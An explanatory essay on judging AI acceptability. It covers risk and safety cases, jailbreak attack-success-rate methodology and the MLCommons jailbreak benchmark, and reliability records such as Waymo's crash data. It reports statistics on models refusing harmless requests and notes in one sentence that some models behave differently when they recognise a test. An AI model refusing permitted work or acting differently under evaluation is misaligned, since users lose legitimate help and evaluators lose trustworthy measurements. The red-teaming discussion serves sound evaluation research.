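# From Robustness Metrics to Acceptability: Judging Whether AI Behaviour Is Acceptable to the People It Affects

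## What it means to call AI behaviour acceptable

An AI system's behaviour is acceptable when the people it affects have good reason to accept both the behaviour and the risk it brings them. Regulators, developers and public bodies must judge this when they decide whether a driverless car may carry passengers, a chatbot may answer questions about medicines, or software may sort benefit claims. They usually start with measurements, such as crashes per million miles or the share of attempts to trick the chatbot that succeed. These measurements are indispensable, but a crash rate does not establish how many crashes are too many or what pedestrians think of the trade-off. To judge acceptability, decision-makers also need a standard of acceptable risk, an account of who bears the risk, and some evidence of what those people themselves think.

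### Reliability, robustness and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, takes two definitions from an international standard. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failing, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance when circumstances vary. Evaluators document reliability with a reliability record, a count of failures over a known amount of use. Adversarial robustness, a narrower term, is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that a judge (a person or another program) counts as successful.

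A system can be reliable and still easy to attack. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) points out that stickers on a stop sign can fool an AI model. A car that has driven a million miles without incident may therefore still be easy to sabotage.

Risk is different from both properties. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether the hazardous event occurs, and on whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the stickered stop sign, these factors are how often cars meet such signs, how often the model misreads them, and whether a backup system or an alert cyclist can still prevent the collision. A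 misreading rate measured in a laboratory covers only the second of these factors. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and an acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for how much residual risk is allowed.

This notion of harm is rather narrow for AI. A family that loses its benefits because software misread its file has suffered no harm in the guide's sense. Habli notes that some writers extend harm to discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. He leaves open whether these belong under "safety" or under ethics more broadly, but asks safety engineers to consider them either way.

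"Affected people" here means everyone whose life the system's behaviour changes. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists the parties around an AI system, separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who need not interact with the system at all. When a hospital buys a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the hospital is the customer and the nurse is the user. The patient is an affected person, and so is the patient's daughter who has to take a week off work. "Stakeholder" is a broader term that also includes investors, suppliers and the developer's own staff. Affected people often include users, but a survey that finds users satisfied can miss most of the people who bear the risk.

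### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", an idea he traces to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). The definition allows some risk because complex technologies are rarely absolutely safe, and a definition that demanded no risk would rule out nearly everything.

The definition has a measurable part, the likelihood and severity of harm, and a judged part, whether that much risk is acceptable to the different people affected. In *Public safety*, a September 1976 editorial in *Physics Today*, Harold L. Davis concluded from Lowrance's book that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety, and that the public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

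Suppose the hospital's ranking tool wrongly delays urgent care for one patient in 10,000. A hospital that sees 200,000 patients a year should expect about 20 such delays. More data on the error rate would narrow any disagreement among statisticians about that figure, but it would not settle whether 20 delays are acceptable. That depends on what the delays do to those patients, whether nurses working without the tool would have made 40 such mistakes, and whether most of the affected patients come from the same poor district.

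The boundary between the two parts is less clear than Davis suggested. Habli holds that risk is not an objective truth, because estimating it depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data or how users will behave. Someone also has to choose which harms to count. NIST accordingly asks for human judgement in choosing both metrics and thresholds. Even so, I think the two parts involve different kinds of disagreement. Evidence about the system can in principle resolve a dispute over likelihood, but people who agree on every number may still disagree about acceptability.

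*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, and that providers test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. It does not specify who judges the risk acceptable. Habli argues that acceptability always raises the questions "to whom" and "given what else", and that affected people, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision.

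People judge AI differently, so it matters who takes part in a study. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which covered ten uses of AI, found that participants accepted personal uses more readily than professional ones, and that acceptance was lower among participants who were not men and among those familiar with AI ethics. The wording of the question matters too. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents built for social interaction, found that in every scenario participants were more willing to see such agents exist for other people than to use them personally. A figure for "public acceptance" of these agents would therefore depend heavily on which of the two a pollster had asked about.

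### Acceptance and acceptability

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, uses "social acceptance" to mean that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology, and "ethical acceptability" to mean a reflection on the technology that takes its moral issues into account. Researchers can observe acceptance, but even a perfect poll would not measure acceptability, which is a judgement about reasons. A community may accept a technology that is ethically unacceptable, or reject one that is acceptable.

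Taebi's example of acceptance without acceptability is a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The company invited local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. That description was accurate, but the company had not told them that the plant would enrich uranium, which carries radiological risks. It had also presented no quantitative assessment of the risk, and had consulted communities farther away while passing over those closest to the proposed sites. People can also accept something unacceptable because they lack alternatives. Taebi warns that if willingness were the only test for hosting other countries' nuclear waste, the waste would tend to flow from rich countries to poor ones. Similarly, a claimant who goes along with an automated benefits decision may not know that software made it, or may have no other office to apply to.

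Wind power is, on the whole, a well-founded technology, but people sometimes refuse it. Taebi cites cases in which the wider public endorsed wind parks while people living near the sites opposed them. Their opposition does not prove that the parks are unacceptable, but it should not be dismissed as mere ignorance either, because the neighbours may carry the burden while a whole region benefits. Scheer and Sonnberger, who study technology and risk, add that people who reject a technology are often rejecting the companies and institutions behind it. A patient may turn down an accurate diagnostic system because she distrusts the firm that will hold her scans, and making the system more accurate would not address her objection.

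Acceptance is therefore evidence of acceptability, sometimes strong evidence, but never a substitute for it. ISO/IEC blurs this distinction by treating "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk as synonyms and defining both as risk that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Read literally, that definition comes close to making the Louisiana risk tolerable because communities had volunteered. But the guide also mentions cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, so its drafters presumably had more than acceptance in mind.

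Taebi concludes that acceptance studies and ethical analysis need each other. Philosophers who work without the opinions of affected people miss local knowledge and override a right to be informed. Elicitation, meaning any organised way of finding out people's judgements, from surveys to citizens' panels, remedies this. But it does not settle whose objections should prevail. That is an ethical question about reasonable rejection, meaning whether someone has an objection that others who also want a fair agreement would have to take seriously.

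### The safety case

Safety engineers have an established form for arguing that a risk is low enough. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes the safety case as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is safe enough to run in a stated setting. It has four parts:

- The claim is what the developer wants others to believe, for instance that a pharmacy's chatbot is acceptably safe for adults asking about common medicines.
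- The evidence consists of test results, analyses, inspections and records from use.
- The argument explains why that evidence supports that claim.
- The context fixes the system, its version, its users and its surroundings.

A safety case has to specify context because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly. Kelly illustrates this by asking the reader to argue that an ordinary house brick is safe. Developers neglect the argument more often than any other part of a safety case. Kelly observes that a company's document titled "Safety Case" is not necessarily a safety case. In his reviews, he found hundreds of pages of failure analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives.

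The reasoning is also inductive, so good evidence makes the claim more probable without proving it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces this form of argument to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out its elements in the 1950s. He used the term "warrant" for the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would make a step in the argument fail. If the pharmacy tested its chatbot only in English and a third of its customers write in Polish, that is a defeater for any claim about customers in general.

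Safety cases began with a nuclear accident in 1957, when one of the plutonium piles at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, although the Act at first exempted Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the nuclear industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965. An act of that year required every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and as Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases*, one of the standard licence conditions is an adequate safety case.

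Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and a major chemical accident struck Seveso in Italy in 1976. By 1984, British rules required operators of major chemical sites to write safety reports. Offshore oil and gas came next, after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, then the railways, after the fire at King's Cross and the crash at Clapham, and high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Kelly concludes that before Piper Alpha and Clapham, safety standards existed and people knew of the dangers, but nobody had demonstrated that they had thought the dangers through. The new rules require the operator to demonstrate this in a written safety case, and an independent regulator challenges the case and can stop the activity. Wilkinson also lists workforce involvement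 as a common feature of the British schemes, partly because poor safety directly affects workers, so the idea that affected people belong in the process did not start with AI.

There is some anecdotal evidence that safety cases work. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that, while preparing its safety case, found long stretches of pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. But Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that they can become mere paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod highlighted this danger.

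Developers of the most capable AI models now use the term "safety case". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but criticise much of the work on such cases for using the name without enough of the method. In that work, the argument for safety is made at the point of release and rests on testers having found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is fit to fly because of engineering decisions its makers took from the start, not just because the test flights succeeded.

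### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

A safety case for AI typically relies on test results, and people easily read more into a test result than it shows. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use an imaginary clinical trial to separate three kinds of claim. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the old one. Reporting this result is a descriptive claim about the trial. Saying that patients outside the trial would see a similar advantage is an inferential claim. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluative claim, which also depends on side effects, cost and access, and the survival figures don't measure these.

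If testers make 1,000 attempts to get the pharmacy's chatbot to explain how to obtain more of a restricted painkiller than the law allows, and the judge marks 20 as successful, the attack success rate is 2%.

The descriptive claim is that the judge marked 20 of these 1,000 attempts, against this version with these settings, as successful. Supporting it requires little more than an accurate log of the prompts, answers, settings and judge's decisions.

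The inferential claim is that about 2% of attempts will succeed once the chatbot is open to the public. If the 1,000 attempts were a random sample of what real attackers will try, and the judge made no mistakes, standard statistics would give a range of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Both conditions are doubtful. Chouldechova and colleagues would have the testers define success, the attacks they want to draw conclusions about, and the time, information and tools the attacker has. The testers would also have to show that the judge applies their definition of success correctly. Running 100,000 attempts of the same kind would narrow the range but would not account for attacks the testers never thought of. To make a claim about harm, the pharmacy must also estimate how many people will try, how many will act on the answer, and who will get hurt.

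The evaluative claim is that the result is good enough. To support it, the pharmacy needs an acceptance criterion that it fixed before seeing the result, and grounds for that criterion beyond its own convenience. It has to say who bears the residual risk, which may include a teenager in the attacker's household who has never opened the app, and it needs evidence of what such people and their families judge acceptable. It also has to show that the attack success rate captures what matters to them. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd measure that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The measurement could be flawless and still have no bearing on safety. Refusal is not equivalent to safety either, although many studies treat it that way. A chatbot that refused every question about painkillers would have an attack success rate of zero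 on the pharmacy's test, but it would also turn away a parent who needs to know whether a child has swallowed too many.

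## What adversarial robustness scores show and what they leave out

The pharmacy chatbot's attack success rate of 2% depends on choices its testers made, and other reasonable choices could have produced a far higher or lower rate for the same chatbot. Readers therefore need to know how testers arrive at such a figure before asking whether it bears on acceptability.

### How testers produce a score

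Testers start with a set of requests the system should refuse. They set how many attempts they will make at each request and what help they may use. A judge marks each answer as a success or failure for the attacker, and the testers apply a scoring rule to turn these marks into a percentage.

A score also depends on how successes are added up, which is easy to overlook. The pharmacy counted attempts, but published studies usually count requests, and often count a request as a success if any attempt at it succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a share of attacks when the figure is a share of requests. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and the judge marks 30 of the 1,000 answers as successes. Under this rule, the score is 30% if the successes fall on 30 different requests, but 3% if they all fall on the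 same three, although the system gave just as many bad answers.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a request has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The system is no weaker than before. The figure is higher because the testers are now measuring success across many attempts instead of one.

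The figure of 392 comes from Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attack methods, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. On the same model, one method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. But for the first method, the testers collected 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while for the second they collected a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

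They also tested how well repetition works alone. They took 160 requests from another study and gave each one, unaltered, to a model 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best attack in the original study scored 88% on the same model. The two judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

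The budget can even reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on one model. The first led by 64% to 32%, but after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, the second led by 66% to 16%. They tested only three small models and 50 requests and did not repeat the whole experiment, so the exact figures matter less than the reversal. They recommend that testers plot successes against the number of attempts.

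The relevant point on that curve depends on who is likely to attack. A curious customer may give up after two tries, while someone with an automated script can make hundreds. Attackers can also vary their method. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of requests broken by at least one version of an attack was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single version.

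### Errors by the judge

Judges make mistakes, and these can be larger than the differences testers are trying to measure. For one kind of translation-based attack, Nguyen and colleagues obtained a score of 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another. The first judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

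Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors when testers make one attempt per request:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true probability that an attack succeeds, and E(ASR) is the score testers should expect on average. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it marks as successes.

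In their example, attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the first system scores 0.46 and the second 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. For the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%. A buyer would conclude that the first system was safer, when the only difference is in the errors the judge makes on each system's answers. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, so testers have to report both error rates separately for each system.

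False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. If the pharmacy's chatbot never gave a forbidden answer, but the judge wrongly flagged 2% of its harmless answers, the pharmacy would still expect a score of 2%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that automated judges often mislabel answers. One judge had flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, drawn from four open models under five kinds of attack, but human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more judges is not a reliable remedy.

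The comparison with a coin flip understates how well judges would do on a complete set of answers. The researchers labelled only answers that a judge had flagged, so they left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But the doubtful answers decide the score, and in one comparison the attack with the highest score had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Their correction multiplies the score by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, so it can lower a score but cannot raise it to account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

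They also propose restricting tests to 41 topics that judges assess more reliably, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This is a disadvantage for affected people, because the tests may then omit harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda, which are no less serious.

Faulty testing tools can also make a system look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) rated attacks on image classifiers by how close each came to the best known result. The same attack scored 90.9% when run from one software library and 26% from another. A developer who used the weaker version could conclude that a fragile classifier was robust.

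### Test requests that break no policy

Even a perfect judge would not help if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of them on the first attempt, without any attack. One reason is that many were innocuous. The adult content category, for example, included a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers.

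Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten requests in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one request would clearly have broken the policy, answering two others clearly would not have, and the remaining seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't ask it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as if the models were breaking an explicit ban. A regulator who relied on those rates might have demanded that the models refuse ordinary questions about politics.

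### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, deals with some of these problems by testing each request both in plain form and in altered forms designed to get past a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The same judge assessed both sets of answers. On average, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for altered ones. The difference between the two rates, called the "Resilience Gap", was 7.57 percentage points.

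| Hazard | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |

Comparing the two rates separates the effect of the attacks from weaknesses the models already had. For weapons, nearly all the unsafe answers appeared only under attack. For suicide and self-harm, the small gap offers little reassurance because the models already failed on 14% of the plain requests. Someone in a crisis is likely to ask plainly, so the rate in the first column matters more to them than the gap.

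Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues do not treat this as proof of strength. A model may have recognised the attack, but it may also have failed to understand the altered request, or the judge may have failed to decode the answer. They recommend reading such scores alongside measures of capability, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

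The benchmark's designers deliberately chose requests that most systems handled safely but at least two of twelve had not, so the percentages do not estimate how the models behave in ordinary use. The judge also made errors on a set of answers that people had labelled, passing 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagging 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. By the formula above, a judge with that false positive rate would give even a flawless model a score of about 38%, twice the rate that the benchmark recorded under attack. The published error rates therefore cannot hold for the whole benchmark, presumably because the full set contains more plain refusals. Nobody can use them to correct the scores, and some of the 7.57-point gap may come from the judge erring more often on altered requests. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the scores as precise, although they consider the judge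 stable enough to grade systems relative to one another.

### What a valid score leaves out

Suppose the pharmacy has solved all these problems, and a single attempt to get the forbidden advice about painkillers has a true 2% chance of succeeding. The pharmacy is considering two deployments of the same chatbot.

In the first, 300 pharmacists use it behind the counter, each with a named account. In the second, the pharmacy offers it to two million customers in a free app. Assume that one user in a hundred makes one such attempt each month. The pharmacists make 36 attempts a year, and on average fewer than one succeeds. The customers make 240,000 attempts a year, and about 4,800 succeed.

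A successful attack also has different consequences in the two groups. A pharmacist probably knows the answer already, and the employer can trace who asked. Some of the customers are dependent on painkillers, and their families will bear much of the harm without having used the app. The attack success rate is 2% in both cases, but the deployment for pharmacists may well be acceptable with ordinary supervision. The one for customers would need much stronger grounds, such as evidence that the answers add little to what anyone can find in a library.

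The scores also leave out severity, because the judge usually marks each answer yes or no. Under the MLCommons rules for most hazards, an answer is unsafe if it endorses or excuses the harmful behaviour or gives usable help with it. An answer that excuses a violent crime therefore counts the same as one that explains how to commit it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers report severity separately from compliance, and that they also report what an attack costs.

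### The cost of refusals

Stricter refusals lower an attack success rate but also turn away legitimate users, like the parent asking about painkillers. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured these unneeded refusals in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage of text in steps instead of writing it word by word. With two existing defences in place, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. But on harmless requests that sound dangerous, the defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. A developer who checked only ordinary questions would have missed almost all of the unneeded refusals, which affect people such as a nurse asking about lethal doses.

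A model that refuses more often is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless requests and complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% and complied with 0.16%. Because the audit compared different models, it does not rule out a trade-off within a single model, and *Beyond the Prompt* found one when researchers added defences to an existing model. But the audit does weaken the argument that a developer cannot make a model safe without frequent refusals.

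Models' errors also affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. The models also tended to protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Most of these models are small and outdated, so the rates may not apply to today's leading systems. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that refusal rates varied with the nationality, religion or gender named in a request.

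How users present themselves can also affect a model's responses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two models the same harmless writing tasks while varying what the user said about himself. The models refused more often when he said he was Black than when he said he was White. When the instructions were in African American or Singaporean English, with no statement of identity, the models almost never refused, but their answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. The researchers constructed the dialect phrases themselves, so real speakers might get different responses. Still, the findings suggest that some people could complain of being refused and others of receiving harsher content, and a system's average refusal rate would not reveal either problem.

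### Who defines success

Every judge relies on a definition of what the system should not do. In the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, this definition often comes from a company's usage policy. Companies have their own reasons for these policies, including legal exposure and reputation, and can change them at will. OpenAI has revised its policy several times since Chu and colleagues wrote their requests. An answer can therefore stop being a violation even though its effect on people has not changed.

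The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model complied with a harmful request, even if the instructions would not have worked. That definition suits a study of whether models comply, but a person worried about injury might care only about instructions that work. For contested harms such as stereotyping, labellers often disagree about which answers are harmful, and the people being stereotyped may judge those answers differently.

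The MLCommons standard permits full answers to medical, legal and financial questions as long as the system adds a disclaimer that it is not a professional and may make mistakes. The benchmark omits these questions, on the grounds that anyone who deliberately gets round a system's safeguards is already ignoring its disclaimers. That reasoning holds for attackers, but not for a pharmacy customer who takes the wrong dose on the chatbot's advice and would hardly agree that a disclaimer made the answer acceptable. The pharmacy could earn an excellent grade on this benchmark without learning anything about such customers.

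### Claims that robustness scores can support

Adversarial robustness tests are necessary for judging whether a system is acceptable. If strangers can easily turn a chatbot against other people, its popularity with users does not make it acceptable to those people. Cinà and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Robustness tests also support several useful claims.

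One confirmed success is enough to show that a weakness exists and to refute any claim that the system never gives the forbidden answer, without any statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of testing but criticise the comparison of percentages. Those comparisons can also be sound if testers use the same requests and budget for each system and check the judge's errors on each one. A developer can then claim that a new safeguard made these attacks succeed less often, or that one version withstands them better than another. If the requests and attempts also resemble what real attackers do, the score can be one factor in an estimate of risk, as it was for the two pharmacy deployments.

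A high attack success rate is stronger evidence about acceptability than a low one. Suppose a public chatbot gives usable instructions for a mass-casualty weapon in 30% of attempts, and experts have confirmed the answers. Decision-makers could reasonably call that unacceptable without a survey. A score of 0% would not show that the chatbot is acceptable, because attackers may find methods the testers did not try, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Even if the attempts were a random sample of real attacks, 1,000 failed attacks in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, or about 700 successful attacks a year in the pharmacy's app.

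## What reliability records show and what they leave out

Reliability records come from ordinary use, or from tests that imitate it, rather than from attacks, but some of the arithmetic is the same. After 1,000 failed attacks, an attack success rate of 0.3% is still possible. That figure comes from a general rule about records without failures, which applies equally to chatbot answers, benefit decisions and miles of driving.

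### The bound for a clean record

Let p be the probability that a system fails on a single use, and assume that the uses are independent. The probability of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

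p ≈ 3/n

If the pharmacy's chatbot answers 10,000 test questions about doses without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million questions a day, that rate would mean 300 wrong answers a day. This is an upper limit, and the real number may be zero. To lower the limit to one wrong answer a day, the pharmacy would need three million test answers without a mistake. A single mistake among the original 10,000 would raise the limit to about 470.

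Even these limits hold only if the test questions resemble real ones, someone notices every mistake, and the 10,000 tests are separate. If the testers wrote 50 questions and reworded each 200 times, they have much less evidence than 10,000 separate questions would give.

### How far a car must drive

Road deaths are so rare per mile that the rule requires very long distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

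That is the minimum, because any death during testing would increase the distance required. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before they released the cars. A record can support claims about injuries much sooner than claims about deaths. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

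### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Software engineers had met this problem much earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an often-quoted requirement for airliners, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what a tester could conclude from t₀ hours without failure if she began with no opinion about the software. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then:

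t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only one chance in eleven of lasting another 10,000. The tester would have to watch it run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing before it had an even chance of lasting a billion more.

Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less. Frequent faults show up first, so those that remain are rare and take longer to find. In one set of test data for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Total testing time grew nearly twelvefold over the same period, from 6,380 units to 74,364.

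The tester might have good reasons to start with a favourable opinion, and Littlewood and Strigini considered several, including the developer's past success, backup components and mathematical proofs. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is far too low for an airliner. Backup programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a proof covers a formal description of the software, not the product in the real world. Combining all this evidence strengthens the case, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

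Very reliable software exists. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this by using the switches, and the argument is about what anyone can demonstrate before the software is used.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected some later writers' reading of their earlier work as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit varies with the system and the evidence, and cheap computers now allow far longer simulated tests, although testers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks its results. Where the evidence still cannot show that a system meets a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that decision-makers could set a less strict one, at least early in the system's life. This would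 openly be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and nobody would need to overstate the technical evidence.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has since driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta (Waymo, 2026). Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and the comparison excludes freeways. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

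| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The precision of these reductions depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had. The overall injury figure is based on about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction if the human rate is treated as exact. The figure for serious injury or death is based on only three crashes, so its interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

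In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in such serious crashes, because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone cannot rule out a rate that high, though the results from the other cities make it unlikely.

The records cannot yet establish a rate of fatal crashes. The distance Kalra and Paddock calculate assumes that nobody dies, and it uses a national death rate that includes freeways. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

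A smaller outside study supports the main finding. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

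None of those crashes was fatal. But average human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have about one chance in three of having none. The study also found that Waymo's cars had 1.19 times the human rate of crashes involving cyclists, based on only three crashes. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate might be less than half the human rate or more than three times as high. Waymo's longer record of injuries to cyclists is much more reassuring, with 9 against an expected 65.

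### Disputes over the human benchmark

Nobody knows exactly how often human drivers crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that drivers don't report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Companies with driverless cars, by contrast, had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the federal rules changed in 2025.

Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues did the opposite. They read the companies' reports and set aside the 78% of crashes that they thought a person would not have reported. The two methods produce very different rates of injury crashes per million miles:

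| | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

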